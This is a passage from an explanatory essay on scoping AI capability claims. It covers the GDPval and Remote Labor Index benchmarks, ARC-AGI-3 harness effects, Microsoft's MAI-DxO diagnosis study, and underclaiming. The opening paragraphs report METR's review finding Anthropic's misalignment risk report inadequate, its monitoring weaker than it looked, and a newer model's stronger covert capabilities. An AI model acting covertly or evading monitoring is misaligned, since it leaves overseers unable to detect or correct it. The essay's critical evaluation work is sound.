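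METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and that the risk in July was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It put less weight on the safeguards and on the training meant to give the models good aims. But it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples left out of the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

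In an earlier case, in May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found the evidence in the company's report inadequate. METR relied instead on its own later tests and on the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field. In both cases, the conclusion was probably true but the published argument didn't support it. Readers who check only whether the reviewer agreed will miss the problem with the argument.

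A safety claim that rests on limited capability is a rule-out claim and has all the weaknesses of one. It also has to be shown again for each new model, whereas good safeguards might still work for a slightly better one. Anthropic's August report covers its models as of 15 July. On 1 September, the company said Mythos 5.1 had somewhat stronger covert capabilities than earlier models, though it argued that this didn't raise the overall risk. METR's agreement in October was about the July models, and anyone who cites it for a later model should first check whether the limit on capability still holds.

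## Scoping a claim of general competence

METR's reviews concerned things that models probably couldn't do. Developers announcing a new model usually make the opposite kind of claim, that it "performs at expert level" or can do much of what people do for a living. Nobody can test every task such a claim covers, so testers choose a few hundred, score the model on each and average the scores. Somebody then gives the average a label like "expert" or "human-level", and readers can rarely tell from the label which tasks the testers chose.

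### From 831 occupations to 220 tasks

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is one of the more careful attempts to measure AI performance on paid work. It starts with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of US gross domestic product. Within each sector, the researchers chose the occupations with the highest total wages among those done mostly on a computer. That left 44 of the 831 occupations for which they had wage data. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks per occupation, based on their own work, and human experts graded the results for five of the 30.

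Each task requires a deliverable, such as a report, a spreadsheet or a set of slides, that takes a professional seven hours on average. Graders from the same occupation ranked the models' work against a human expert's without being told which was which. Each model attempted each of the 220 tasks three times, and three graders judged each attempt. Graders rated 47.6 percent of Claude Opus 4.1's deliverables as good as the human's or better, the best result of any model tested. Patwardhan and colleagues concluded that the best models were "approaching industry experts in deliverable quality".

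"Approaching" is a fair word, although counting ties as successes makes the model look slightly better. The human won the other 52.4 percent of comparisons. If two equally good workers tied a tenth of the time, each would win or tie 55 percent, so parity on this measure is somewhat above 50 percent.

The average also can't support a claim about any single occupation. A model that matched the human on all five of an occupation's tasks could still have a true success rate as low as 55 percent, because a model with that rate would match all five about 5 percent of the time. GDPval also leaves out manual work and anything that depends on extensive unwritten knowledge, private data, specialised company software or talking to other people. Each request includes all the context, which employees often have to find out for themselves. When Patwardhan and colleagues removed some of it, the model they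 tested did worse. The results support a claim about well-specified office tasks, but they don't show that a model could do any of the 44 jobs.

### The Remote Labor Index

In the same month, the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI published a test that gives a very different impression. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, collected 240 complete freelance projects, most of them by paying freelancers for samples of past work. They gave AI agents the original briefs and files, and evaluators compared the results with what the freelancers had delivered. The best agent completed 2.5 percent of the projects. The two tests differ in several ways:

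| Part of the claim | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| System and setup | Seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, some with web search and other tools | Several AI agents, with no fixed software environment |
| Task | One deliverable from a full set of instructions; 7 hours of human work on average | A whole project from a brief; 28.9 hours on average, with a median of 11.5 |
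| Range of inputs | 220 tasks from 44 occupations | 240 projects (230 of them for scoring) from 23 kinds of freelance work, including game development, architecture and product design |
| Measure | Experts in the occupation rank unlabelled work | Trained workers and subject experts compare the agent's files with the freelancer's |
| Comparison or threshold | At least as good as the human's | At least as good as the human's, and acceptable to a reasonable client |
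| Best result | 47.6 percent | 2.5 percent |

Rough arithmetic suggests that the length of the projects alone probably doesn't account for the gap. If a model had a 47.6 percent chance of getting through each seven hours of work to a professional standard, and had to succeed in every such stretch to complete a project, it would complete a project of median length about 30 percent of the time. Half the projects are that length or shorter, so it should complete at least 15 percent of all projects, six times as many as the best agent did.

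The kind of work seems to matter more. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval's tasks as work common to many professions, such as writing, web search and administration. They deliberately included much more design, audio and video work in their own benchmark. An agent that writes a good report may be unable to tell whether its own animation looks right.

The requirement that a client would accept the work may also matter. In GDPval, a model can beat a flawed human deliverable even if a client would have rejected both. The freelancers were selling samples of past work and probably left out their worst. To separate these explanations, OpenAI's graders could say whether they would accept each deliverable, and the other team could publish separate scores for its writing and data projects.

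Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index agreed with one another more than 94 percent of the time, but two people who each passed 2.5 percent of projects at random would agree 95 percent of the time. A measure that corrects for chance, like the Cohen's kappa that Toral and colleagues used, would be more informative.

Mazeika and colleagues also draw a very broad conclusion about AI agents, that "most economically valuable remote work currently remains far beyond their capabilities". Their score counts a project that needs an hour of corrections as a failure, the same as a useless one, so it can't show how much of the work an agent could do with some help. They also excluded work that involves dealing with people or that evaluators couldn't easily check on a website. A better-scoped claim would be that, in October 2025, no agent tested could complete more than 2.5 percent of these projects to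 a professional standard by itself.

That claim is compatible with the GDPval result, because a company could have found the same model useful for drafting reports and useless for making a promotional film. Both scores are for systems from autumn 2025, so neither should replace a test of the models available in December 2026.

### One model, two scores

Even with the tasks held constant, the setup can change the result enormously. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out both the rules and the goal. Its maker, the ARC Prize Foundation, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with two *harnesses*, meaning the software that connects a model to a test. In the standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted one uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning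 between moves and to condense long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for both at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The score depends heavily on the effort setting in the standard harness but very little in the adapted one. A tester who tried only the low setting in the standard harness would have reported 17.5 percent. The best adapted run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

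OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, stated that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score", without naming the setup beside the figure. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised OpenAI for using that score to declare the era of artificial general intelligence (AGI). But its headline overstates the harness's role, since the adapted harness gives the model no knowledge of the games and mainly lets it keep using its earlier reasoning.

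In November, ARC Prize tested a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) quotes its scores as 100 percent in the adapted setup and 70.3 percent in the standard one. The adapted score is better evidence of what the model can do, since customers can use those features too, but the standard score is fairer for comparing it with rivals, because every model gets the same interface. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), so Astra trailed it there despite being the first model to reach 100 percent. Comparing the two at their best would require Claude's score in a setup adapted to Anthropic's models.

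The human comparison also needs care. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra, at maximum effort in the adapted harness, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. That baseline is the median for members of the public who finished the level, so it excludes everyone who didn't. Similarly, the statement that humans can solve every game doesn't mean that each person can. For the previous version, ARC-AGI-2, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that between two and ten people tried each task and at least two solved it, so someone could have failed many tasks without affecting the claim that humans solved "100 percent" of them.

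ARC Prize considers the result real progress but not proof of AGI, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. Much of what people do lacks the fixed rules and definite goals of the games.

### Rewriting a medical claim

On 22 October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, an AI system for medical diagnosis. The company announced it under the title *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The study compared the system with general physicians on complex cases, without involving any patients. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) described a tool that "diagnoses patients step by step" and was more than twice as accurate as the physicians.

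Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, describe the design in an earlier version of the study. They turned 304 consecutive case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations, which go like this:

1. The physician or AI system reads a summary of two or three sentences.
2. It asks questions and orders tests. A language model called the gatekeeper, which has the full case report, reveals only what the player asks for. If the report doesn't include a test, the gatekeeper invents a plausible result.
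3. The player commits to one diagnosis.
4. Another language model, the judge, compares this with the published diagnosis on a scale from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct, because the patient's treatment would be largely the same.

MAI-DxO makes one language model play five doctors. One keeps a list of likely diseases, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading theory, one objects to wasteful spending, and one checks the others' work.

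The published study reports that MAI-DxO was 83 percent accurate on the journal's cases. *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), a Korean news report, gives the physicians' accuracy as 22 percent without reference materials and 36 percent with textbooks and internet searches. On a second set of cases, from US emergency admissions, MAI-DxO scored 80 percent and physicians 47 percent. The news report opens by describing the system as up to 3.7 times as accurate as doctors for rare diseases and emergencies, a ratio that comes from the journal's cases and physicians who couldn't look anything up. The ratio is 2.3 when physicians could use references, and 1.7 for the emergency admissions.

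The six parts of the claim look like this:

| Part of the claim | What the study supports |
|---|---|
| System and setup | MAI-DxO with the best of the language models tried |
| Task | Asking for information, ordering tests and naming a diagnosis, all in text |
| Range of inputs | Very hard cases from one journal, and more typical ones from US hospital records |
| Measure | Share of diagnoses that match the recorded one closely enough, according to a language model |
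| Comparison or threshold | Generalist physicians working alone |
| Strength | Usually does, in 83 and 80 percent of cases |

The first row matters because much of the system's accuracy comes from the model inside it. In the earlier version, OpenAI's o3 scored 78.6 percent alone. MAI-DxO raised that to 79.9 percent while cutting the cost of tests by about 70 percent, or to 85.5 percent at nearly the original cost. The Ukrainian news report *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026) makes the same point about the published study, in which GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 produced the best results. Microsoft's five-doctor arrangement can account for the savings and a few points of accuracy, but not for most of the lead over physicians.

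The scoring looks solid. Using o3 to judge diagnoses it had helped to make risks the kind of bias described for translation metrics, so physicians checked 112 of its judgments. They disagreed with five, four of which they thought were too strict. An error rate that low can't explain a lead of 47 points.

The range of inputs is harder to defend as a basis for broad claims. Taking consecutive cases prevented the team from choosing favourable ones, but the journal publishes these cases because they are puzzling. *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, a *Nature* study that tested Google's AMIE system on the same series, warns that performance on these cases "in no way reflects a broader measure of competence in a physician's duties". The number of cases behind the 83 percent also needs checking. News reports mention 304 or "more than 300", but Nori and colleagues'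 benchmark website, *SDBench*, states that published results exclude the cases set aside for development.

The broadest claim this evidence supports is: "In simulated text consultations, MAI-DxO with its best underlying model reached the recorded diagnosis in 83 percent of very hard journal cases and 80 percent of more typical US emergency admissions, while generalist physicians working alone did so in 36 percent (with reference materials) and 47 percent." This is a strong claim, and including the emergency admissions extends it beyond rare diseases.

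Several kinds of evidence would widen it further:

- **Specialists or teams as the comparison.** Hospitals normally send cases this difficult to them, as both news reports point out, and neither took part.
- **Real patients.** The gatekeeper answers in clinical language and never forgets a symptom, whereas members of the public often leave out something important when they consult a chatbot. Microsoft has begun a study with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.
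- **People with nothing seriously wrong.** Every journal case has a diagnosis worth publishing, so the 83 percent can't show how often the system would frighten a healthy person or order needless tests.
- **Physicians using the system.** A hospital that plans to give it to doctors needs to know how they do with it and without it. The AMIE study made this comparison and found that clinicians listed the right diagnosis more often with AMIE than with internet searches and other resources.
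- **Better health.** A correct diagnosis helps only if somebody acts on it in time.

Some of this evidence exists for other systems. The Public's Radio's *In real world test an AI model did better than ER doctors* covers another study in *Science*, in which an OpenAI model diagnosed real emergency cases from Beth Israel. The model did better overall than two experienced physicians at three points between arrival and admission. This makes it more likely that MAI-DxO would also do well on real cases, but claiming that it does would still require testing it on them.

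"Medical superintelligence" would require much more, because medicine also includes treating patients, operating on them and deciding with them what risks to take. Microsoft's title doesn't strictly claim that the company has built it. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called the result a step towards it. That is a forecast, and it needs the same kind of support as Dostert's in 1954.

### Claiming too little

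Always choosing the most modest interpretation leads to different mistakes. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), the language researcher Samuel Bowman argued that his colleagues were reacting to hype by describing failures in ways that made the technology look weaker than it was. One of his examples is a 2017 experiment in which adding a distracting sentence caused reading-comprehension programs to give wrong answers. Researchers kept citing it as evidence of a weakness in current systems after much better programs had replaced the ones tested.

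Bowman gave two main reasons to worry about underclaiming. Researchers who understate what systems can do lose the credibility they need to warn about harm from systems already in use, such as biased software for screening job applicants. Underclaiming also leaves people unprepared for what more capable systems will do.

Researchers who understate AI capabilities don't correct for companies that overstate them, because readers can't average two errors without knowing the size of either. An employer who believes the exaggeration may replace staff too early, and a government that believes the dismissal may not plan for job losses. Because companies have money and publicity behind their overclaims, researchers have good reason to publicise failures widely, and they can do so while describing those failures accurately. Bowman's point about credibility is less certain, since it is a prediction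 about how audiences behave, and sceptics don't always lose credibility when they are wrong.

Recent limits on AI capability have often been short-lived. In January 2026, *ARC Prize 2025* said that ARC-AGI tasks "remain hard for AI systems, yet easy for humans". By November, according to the scores Mowshowitz quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8 percent on ARC-AGI-2. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the next version in March, in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), leading models scored under 1 percent. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in the standard harness. ARC Prize had also expected AI systems to keep needing more actions than people, even in games the systems could solve, but it has since reported that this was wrong for the leading models.

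"ARC-AGI tasks are hard for AI" was a reasonable summary in January but is false now. Naming the models and the date adds only a few words and prevents most underclaiming of the kind Bowman described, because a claim like "Leading models scored under 1 percent on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026" will stay true however good later models become.

Underclaims can also come from weak elicitation. More than half of the PDF files that GPT-5 produced for GDPval contained stray black squares. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a general prompt telling the model to check its work, including by viewing its files as images. The squares disappeared, and in an experiment that used the prompt, the model's win rate against the human experts rose by five percentage points. A tester who had stopped at the first result would have mistaken a fault that better instructions could fix for a limit on the model's ability.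 But with the prompt, 64 percent of its PowerPoint files still had glaring formatting errors, down from 86 percent, so the weakness was partly real.

Explaining why a system failed, if anyone knows, helps readers judge when the limit might end. Bar-Hillel attributed programs' failure on the pen sentence to their lack of ordinary knowledge, which told readers what would have to change. If agents failed the Remote Labor Index's animation projects because they couldn't judge their own videos, the test is worth running again once a model can judge its own.

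### Revising a claim in both directions

The advantage Microsoft claims for its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, has already shrunk once. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, June 2025) announced that the system's rate of correct diagnoses was "more than four times higher than a group of experienced physicians", at 85.5 percent compared with 20 percent. In the published study, the system's accuracy is about the same, but physicians with reference materials reach 36 percent, so the ratio is 2.3. A hospital relying on the 2025 announcement would have overestimated the system's advantage over doctors who can look things up, as most doctors can.

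The underlying model can change too. The 56 most recent cases in the earlier version were meant to check for memorisation, since many came out after the tested models' training had ended. A model trained later may have had them in its training data, so anyone who repeats the test with a new model needs newer cases, even if the rest of the setup stays the same.

A developer can prepare for such changes by publishing the test date with the claim and saying what would prompt a retest, such as a new underlying model, a fault in the scoring or a better human comparison. If MAI-DxO does well with patients in Boston, Microsoft can drop the word "simulated" from its claim for the kinds of patient in that study. If it does badly, the 83 percent figure will still be accurate for the simulation, but hospitals will have good reason not to rely on that figure.
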